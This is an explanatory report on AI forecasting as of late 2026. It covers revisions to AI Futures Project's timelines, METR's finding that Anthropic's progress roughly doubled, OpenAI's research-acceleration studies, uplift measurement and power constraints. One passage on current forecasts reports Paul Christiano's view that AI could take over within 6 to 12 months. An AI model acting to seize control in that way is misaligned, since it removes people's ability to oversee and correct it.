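AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published an unusually complete record of how its forecasts changed and why. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, but their median estimates were later. Many of their forecasts since then concern an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

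| Date of forecast | TED-AI median, Kokotajlo | TED-AI median, Lifland | AC median, Kokotajlo | AC median, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained the first change, which was to later dates. Progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the team had corrected its model and then built a new one. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years. Several newspapers reported a much bigger change because they compared the old mode with a new median or with a default setting on the team's website.

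In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reversed part of that change, moving the forecasts earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

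In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast slightly earlier and added two ways to date the AC, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20x. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in November 2027.

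Kokotajlo found that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. All the authors now moved their forecasts much earlier, expecting SAR in 2027 and putting the chance of TED-AI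 before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the team had raised this to 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that uplift, meaning AI's contribution to AI research, was much further behind the scenario than the other measures. By November the team put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. The size of this speed-up was especially surprising because the team had been tracking it. Such a large change in three months suggests that the earlier estimates of uplift, the new one, or both were poor.

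### Good updating or overconfident models?

Forecasters who use evidence well may change their forecasts, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next change, because their current probability already reflects everything they expect to learn. Lifland's early record fails this test because the median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. This suggests that each revision was too small. The median has since moved in both directions.

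Readers can also check how likely a swing of a given size would be if the forecaster were well calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, the chance that the forecast will ever climb to 50% is at most 40%. Half of the forecasts that climb to 50% should come true, so if more than 40% climbed that high, more than 20% of the events would happen. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve implies a probability between 10% and 27% for TED-AI by the end of 2027. Going from there to the team's November range is a large move, but a careful forecaster will sometimes make one. Part of the move may also reflect a change in what the team was forecasting, since it decided in August to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible.

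This reflects worse on the model than on the people. A single result that the model had rated below 4% could be bad luck, but the team's response shows how little it trusted those odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment like METR's would indicate a 1.7-fold speed-up 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. After seeing that assessment, someone who fully believed the 4% would raise the probability of a real speed-up to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which amounts to treating the estimate as true.

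They may have been right to do so, but any error in it now carries over to their November dates. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. The dates also depend on the choice of data. Runs that matched the November speed-up gave a median for SAR of February 2027, and the date moved later when the team required runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

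The August forecasts suggest how a planner can allow for this. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although they shared a model and most of their evidence. Lifland had deliberately allowed for undiscovered mistakes. In 2025 the same practice had led Lifland to choose a later date than the model's for a similar coding milestone, and in August Lifland still thought the later date looked more accurate. The November surprise went the other way, which suggests widening a model's range on both sides.

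Some forecasters were also slow to react. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November revisions but argues that many people should have made them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving internally. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Both criticisms can be right, since people who ignore gradual evidence tend to overreact to dramatic evidence.

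### The current spread

Besides AI Futures Project's November dates, prominent forecasts at the end of 2026 include those of Zvi Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon and, as Mowshowitz reports, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought it was at least most of a decade away. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median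 of 2040 for full automation.

Christiano's figure of months is a warning about a possible takeover, while Erdil's 2040 is a median for automating all work, so the two are not directly comparable. The closest comparison is between AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 and Erdil's 20% for something slightly harder a year later. These estimates differ by a factor of two or three, and even Erdil, the sceptic, gives a one-in-five chance of extraordinary change within about two years.

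These people are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Most of them write or speak about AI for a living, follow one another closely and were responding to the same report. The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel gave answers that imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but it answered in the spring, before that report existed. A planner shouldn't assume that the panel's views are the same now, or that they have moved as far as the commentators' did.

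News coverage hides most of these differences. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Every forecaster on the list, including Erdil, could accept that sentence, because "may" covers any probability above zero.

### A checklist for reading a forecast

The right-hand column applies each question to AI Futures Project's November forecast of TED-AI.

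| Question | Answer for the November forecast |
|---|---|
| What is the event, and what does the forecast assume? | TED-AI before 2028, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Is the figure a mode, a median or a chance by a deadline? | A chance by a deadline (35–65%), so it isn't a prediction that TED-AI will arrive in 2027 |
| How old is it, and how carefully did its makers check it? | 10 November 2026; they published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors |
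| How did they get the date, and how does that method usually fail? | Extrapolation, plus a model filtered to fit new data; the trend may break, and the new data may be wrong |
| What is their record, and on which questions? | Reality ran at 70–90% of the *AI 2027* pace up to August; they have no record on TED-AI itself |
| Do the supporting methods share data? | Yes, several depend on information about one company, Anthropic |
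| Would they benefit if people believed it? | They want a pause in AI development, which an early date supports, though their forecasts may be why they want one |
| How have they moved before, and why? | Later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026, with published reasons each time |
| What do well-informed people who disagree say? | Erdil gives about 20% to a slightly harder event by a date one year later |

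## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, mainly because of one new estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress. To judge dates like these, a planner needs to know how much AI is speeding up AI research now and whether that speed-up will keep growing by itself. A speed-up that stays about the same size brings transformative AI closer by a limited amount, but if each advance makes the next one come sooner, many years of progress could fit into a few.

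### The feedback loop and what works against it

Inside an AI company, research feedback works roughly like this:

1. Researchers use the company's best model to write code, run experiments and find faults.
2. With its help, they discover better algorithms sooner than they otherwise would.
3. The better algorithms let the company train a more capable model with the same compute, or run more copies of a model on the same chips.
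4. Researchers hand more of their work to the improved model, and the loop starts again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that using AI to speed up research could matter enormously, because research currently depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. They estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once AI can substitute for researchers, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

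Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Removing duplicated text from training data improved language models, for example, but a company gains from that discovery only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-larger research effort. AI can keep accelerating AI research only if it adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

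### The condition for acceleration

A number, r, can summarise this contest. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In symbols, S = E^r, where S is software quality (how much research a fixed stock of chips can do) and E is cumulative research effort.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. The amount of research done each month then rises in proportion to S, and the condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

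1. To double S, the company must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the AI supplies effort twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The table's last column gives the time for five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, if the first takes six months (an invented figure).

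| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 times | 26 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.4 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 times | 1.3 years |

Under the equation, each round of progress takes longer than the last when r is below 1, even if AI does all the research. A machine able to design better machines therefore might not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

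AI can still speed up research when r is below 1, but it can't keep accelerating it without more chips or people. Companies are adding both, so progress could still be very fast. An r above 1 might not last, because researchers could run out of good ideas or hit a bottleneck.

### Estimates of r

In principle, r can be estimated from historical data. If software quality doubled four times while cumulative research effort doubled three times, r would be about 1.33. But both counts are uncertain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse used threefold a year for training algorithms, and other estimates differ much more. The history is also ambiguous because researchers made their discoveries while their compute was growing quickly. Crediting all the progress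 to research effort would make the estimate of r too high.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did much to establish this framing in 2025. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues interpret Eth and Davidson's historical estimates, and 2024 estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that software progress does not accelerate when research effort is fixed. This doesn't settle whether r is above 1, because r describes what happens when better software increases the research effort.

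*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that drops the assumption of full automation. Tadepalli objects that the usual model assumes enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. The new model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do will slow the rest. The company also has to spread the same chips over more tasks if only capability improves. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

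In the paper's notation, efficiency returns are λη/β and capability returns are λμ/((1 − σ)β). Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much parallel research effort adds after accounting for duplicated work, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%.

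These are the latest estimates, along with the level that each would have to reach for a self-sustaining acceleration:

| Source | Quantity | Estimate | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Efficiency returns | 1.07 (95% interval 0.45–2.52) | Above 1 |
| Tadepalli | Capability returns | 3.45 (95% interval 0.60–8.22) | Above 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research productivity per point of AI capability | About 9% | 15% |

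Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Acceleration occurred in none of the runs where that rate was in the lowest fifth and in 85% of those where it was in the highest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten.

The third row comes from a rough calculation using a capability index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but has been strengthening. By their figures, the gain would have to rise by only about two-thirds for the loop to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam draws on their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), but thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger. Cunningham and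 colleagues' 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own uplift. If engineers exaggerate, the true gap is wider and closer to Naam's estimate.

The 49% figure is probably too high as an estimate of what fixed compute would permit, because Tadepalli's model covers the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training. A shortage of compute for either purpose could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

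### Why uplift overstates progress

People who use AI at work usually report speedups on the tasks they use it for. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work seven times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A 100-day project would then take 40 days for the unchanged part and about 8.6 days for the rest. That is 48.6 days in total, or about 2.1 times faster. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so it could never go more than 2.5 times faster.

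A second discount applies because research progress speeds up less than the researchers do. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a team with seven times as many ideas doesn't get seven times as much compute. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, the company needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. At an elasticity well above 1, more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones or learn more from small ones.

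This table shows research output relative to its starting level, assuming labour and experimental compute matter equally at the start. The figures are only illustrative, because the elasticity of 0.61 comes from Tadepalli's model, where it describes substitution between research tasks.

| Change in inputs | Output at elasticity 0.61 | Output at elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times the labour, same compute | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
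| Unlimited labour, same compute | 3.0 times | No limit |
| 7 times the labour, twice the compute | 3.3 times | 3.7 times |

At the lower elasticity, doubling compute for the faster researchers speeds up research more than giving them unlimited AI help with no extra compute. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips, and the extra chips make it hard to tell afterwards how much of the progress came from AI.

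"Uplift" can also refer to several different quantities. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a stricter one called "serial labor acceleration". A company has fourfold acceleration if AI is as useful to it as having no AI but having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level.

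### What direct measurements have shown

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Most of them thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its benefit by 40 percentage points.

The 19% figure was measured with tools that are now well out of date. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR found some evidence of a speed-up and thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. But it considered the new data very weak, because it had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and because it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

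The trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, because much of the later evidence depends on them. Tadepalli describes informal polls at Anthropic in which staff clicked an emoji to show how much faster the newest model made them. The reported uplift reached 12 times in October 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and poor framing.

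Counting output avoids some of these problems but creates others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People write more code when it takes less effort, including code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before.

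### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

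METR's conclusion that Anthropic's pace had probably about doubled applies to well-specified tasks and takes March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the estimates that METR got from the index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
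| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which takes one way of analysing the data for granted.

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison is distorted and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

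The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that released models alone could suggest a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis posted on a forum, found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. The difference matters because a jump brings later dates forward once, while a steeper trend keeps bringing them forward.

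#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. The factor for AI alone is then 1.7, the same as Lifland and colleagues inferred. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one and AI is responsible for half the increase, the factor is only 1.2.

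Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR thought other factors had probably influenced the early part, in late 2025. Capability trends have sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason before answering brought a one-off jump on three measures of capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of earlier models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

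METR's main estimate is higher than informed people had expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, a combined measure of chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The main estimate uses a different measure, but a doubling at one company in 2026 makes those odds look low.

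#### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material.

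METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The full case may still be stronger than the public one, as Mowshowitz infers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that largely on trust because the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted too.

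Anthropic's incentives are mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome news of rapid progress, but the finding also strengthens the case for regulating the company, and its chief executive called for a slower pace during the assessment.

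An earlier disclosure shows how much the wording of a result can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official waiting for Anthropic to announce a doubling could have missed one.

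### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI has published two studies with more detail about how its researchers use AI. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

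Those figures measure how much the researchers used AI, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not grow as fast as that use. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

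The second study, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. An average across all these tasks would hide weaknesses that could delay the rest of the work.

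The study also gives reason to doubt that output rises in proportion to AI use. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum commentary on the data, that researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Either a shortage of compute for experiments or a shift towards fewer, better experiments would produce this pattern, so the number of experiments alone can't show how much research has sped up.

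Grendel1209 argues that the study should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI were nearly doubling the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing a large gain too. This is a reasonable argument against a very high uplift at Anthropic, though the two companies may use their models differently. It is weaker evidence against the acceleration itself, which METR measured from the models' scores.

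### Is AI really causing the acceleration?

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them and published several objections in late November. One is that METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation for the acceleration, but not a faster increase in the compute used for experiments. Under a model of Greenblatt's, if experimental compute had grown to twice its usual level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI uplift. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to be about as important as uplift in explaining the acceleration. If the two contributed equally to a 1.9-fold speedup, each would account for a factor of about 1.4.

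A company might have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. This is a fair account of the past, but a forecaster still has to separate AI's direct effect from the effect of extra compute, because a company can copy better software at almost no cost, but not chips.

Tadepalli also argues that the reported uplift is implausible. In Greenblatt's model, a serial labour acceleration of 7 is enough to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. A company with that much uplift should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

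OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a serial labour acceleration of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The trades are hypothetical, but researchers have to consider what they would lose, so their answers are harder to inflate than a direct estimate of how many times faster AI makes their work.

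The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out what AI was already contributing in late 2025, so 1.3 is too low as a measure of total uplift. The figure is closer to what a planner needs to explain the recent acceleration, because METR's baseline period ended in October 2025. The median could also miss large gains among the heaviest users, some of whom run up bills of $23,000 a day. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

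Multiplying 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.12 for uplift gives about 1.4, the same as METR's estimate across all developers. Both inputs are rough, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, Tadepalli's account can explain the lower estimate but not the estimate of 1.9. Explaining 1.9 would require either that AI is helping Anthropic much more than OpenAI's survey implies, or that something else is speeding up Anthropic's progress.

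Google's recent progress is a less direct objection. If better internal AI were now the main driver of progress, the companies that had it should be pulling away from the rest. Instead, Google closed much of the gap in released models within six months, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. But Google may still be behind on unreleased models, as Tadepalli admits, and it could have caught up by using more compute. Google's progress is better evidence against one company gaining an unbeatable lead than against AI speeding up research everywhere.

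### Do benchmark gains carry over to real research?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on time horizons with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. For September's best models, extrapolating from benchmarks gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's central estimate for real research tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes at Google. When Naam used the same models for both estimates, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41.

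Naam acknowledges three criticisms: the capability index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible because someone left out a file or asked for something that can't work, an AI must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon could then be very short even if it often completed long tasks.

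In OpenAI's figures, agents that reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes still complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Success would fall much faster if difficulty depended mostly on length. Agents seem to fail for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or an unfamiliar system, and people can sometimes fix these problems by stepping in.

Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against full automation than against a speed-up. An agent that fails half the time can save a researcher days if its work is quick to check, but it can't run a laboratory alone. SAR requires a company to do without its human researchers, so forecasts of SAR should give more weight to reliability on messy work than to scores on well-specified tasks, which are mostly what METR's finding covers.

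### What a planner can infer

Under the main interpretations of the evidence, AI currently speeds up progress at a leading company by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The low end fits OpenAI's survey and the high end fits METR's judgement about Anthropic. Given what Tadepalli's 49% leaves out, the chance that the loop could sustain an acceleration without more chips is probably somewhat below one-half, which is high enough to justify planning for that outcome but not assuming it.

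Planners should give most weight to measures of how fast models improve, and to researchers' answers about what they would trade for their AI tools. Spending on AI, lines of code and self-reported speedups can all rise tenfold while progress speeds up by much less.

In an invented example, a funder thinks that SAR is four years of progress away at the pace of 2024–25. A grant for research on supervising automated researchers would take two and a half years to produce results. It will be in time if the average pace is less than 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, times the old one:

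| Average pace compared with 2024–25 | Years until SAR | Is the grant in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 | Yes |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 | Yes |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 | No |
| 2.8 times | 1.4 | No |

The cause of the acceleration matters as well as its size. Suppose the pace is now 1.9 times normal, but after one year experimental compute falls back to its usual trend and only AI's contribution remains. The first year covers 1.9 years of normal progress and leaves 2.1. If AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7, SAR arrives after about 2.2 years, before the grant's results at 2.5 years. If AI multiplies it by 1.4, SAR and the results arrive at the same time. Both SAR dates would be earlier if uplift kept growing, as it has during 2026.

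The funder can act without settling this question. If the researchers can deliver their most useful results within two years, the grant will help as long as AI research moves no more than twice as fast as it used to. METR's main estimate and Tadepalli's lower one are both within that limit.

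## Estimating what could slow progress down

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating over the next year. Limits could still tighten after that, or slow the steps that follow automated AI research. The main possible limits are electric power, chips, training data, money, slow adoption and deliberate restraint. They act at different speeds and affect different events, so a planner needs to know how much each one constrains progress now, what could ease it and how long that would take.

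### Electric power

A data centre can run only as many chips as it can supply with electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether developers could keep making their largest training runs four times bigger each year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow by then:

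| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, using data centres across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (the minimum time each training step takes) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was probably feasible, and that companies would run short of power first and chips second.

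A run that size would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), at a time when all US data centres were using about 20 GW. A company can take power from the grid or arrange its own supply on site. On-site supply saves on connection costs but can cause disputes. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts (MW) from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the deal to 300 MW, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. New gas or solar plants take three to five years from the decision to build them. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that could afford the chips could probably afford the power too.

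Companies have since added power faster than the study projected. Its projection for AI data centres in the US was about 30 GW by 2030, but AI computing worldwide was already drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expected to pass 10 GW in 2027.

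Bigger sites may take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical lead times of one to two years for a large cluster of chips and one to three years for a site of more than a gigawatt. Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five years. A company that has to commit that far ahead can't wait to see whether its next few models make money, and may build less as a result. So far, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, but this may understate how long such sites usually take, because those built quickly are the first to appear in the record.

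Better chips also relieve a power shortage. Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt has been rising by roughly 40% a year. If companies could get no additional power, their compute would grow more slowly, but they could still expand it at about that 40% rate by replacing old chips.

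#### From gigawatts to training runs

The following example converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW into a year's training capacity. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | About 895,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, including cooling and other equipment | 1.7 million |
| Find their top speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second each, at 16-bit precision | 1.7 × 10²¹ a second |
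| Allow for idle time and waiting | 40% of top speed | 6.8 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Run them for a year | 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds | 2.1 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Take the share used for training | One-third | 7 × 10²⁷ operations |

The 40% comes from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, while the chips could have done about 10²⁶ at top speed. The one-third follows Epoch AI's estimate that companies split power roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users.

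The chip count is the least certain step. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, gets about 700,000 H100-equivalents from 1.1 GW. At that ratio, the estimate falls to 5 × 10²⁷. Training at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast, would raise the original estimate to 1.4 × 10²⁸.

By the central estimate, the training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would need 28 times OpenAI's yearly training capacity at the end of 2025. That capacity will reach the required level in mid-2028 if it grows fourfold a year, or in the second half of 2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 projection therefore still looks feasible if a company is willing to devote a whole year's training compute to one model.

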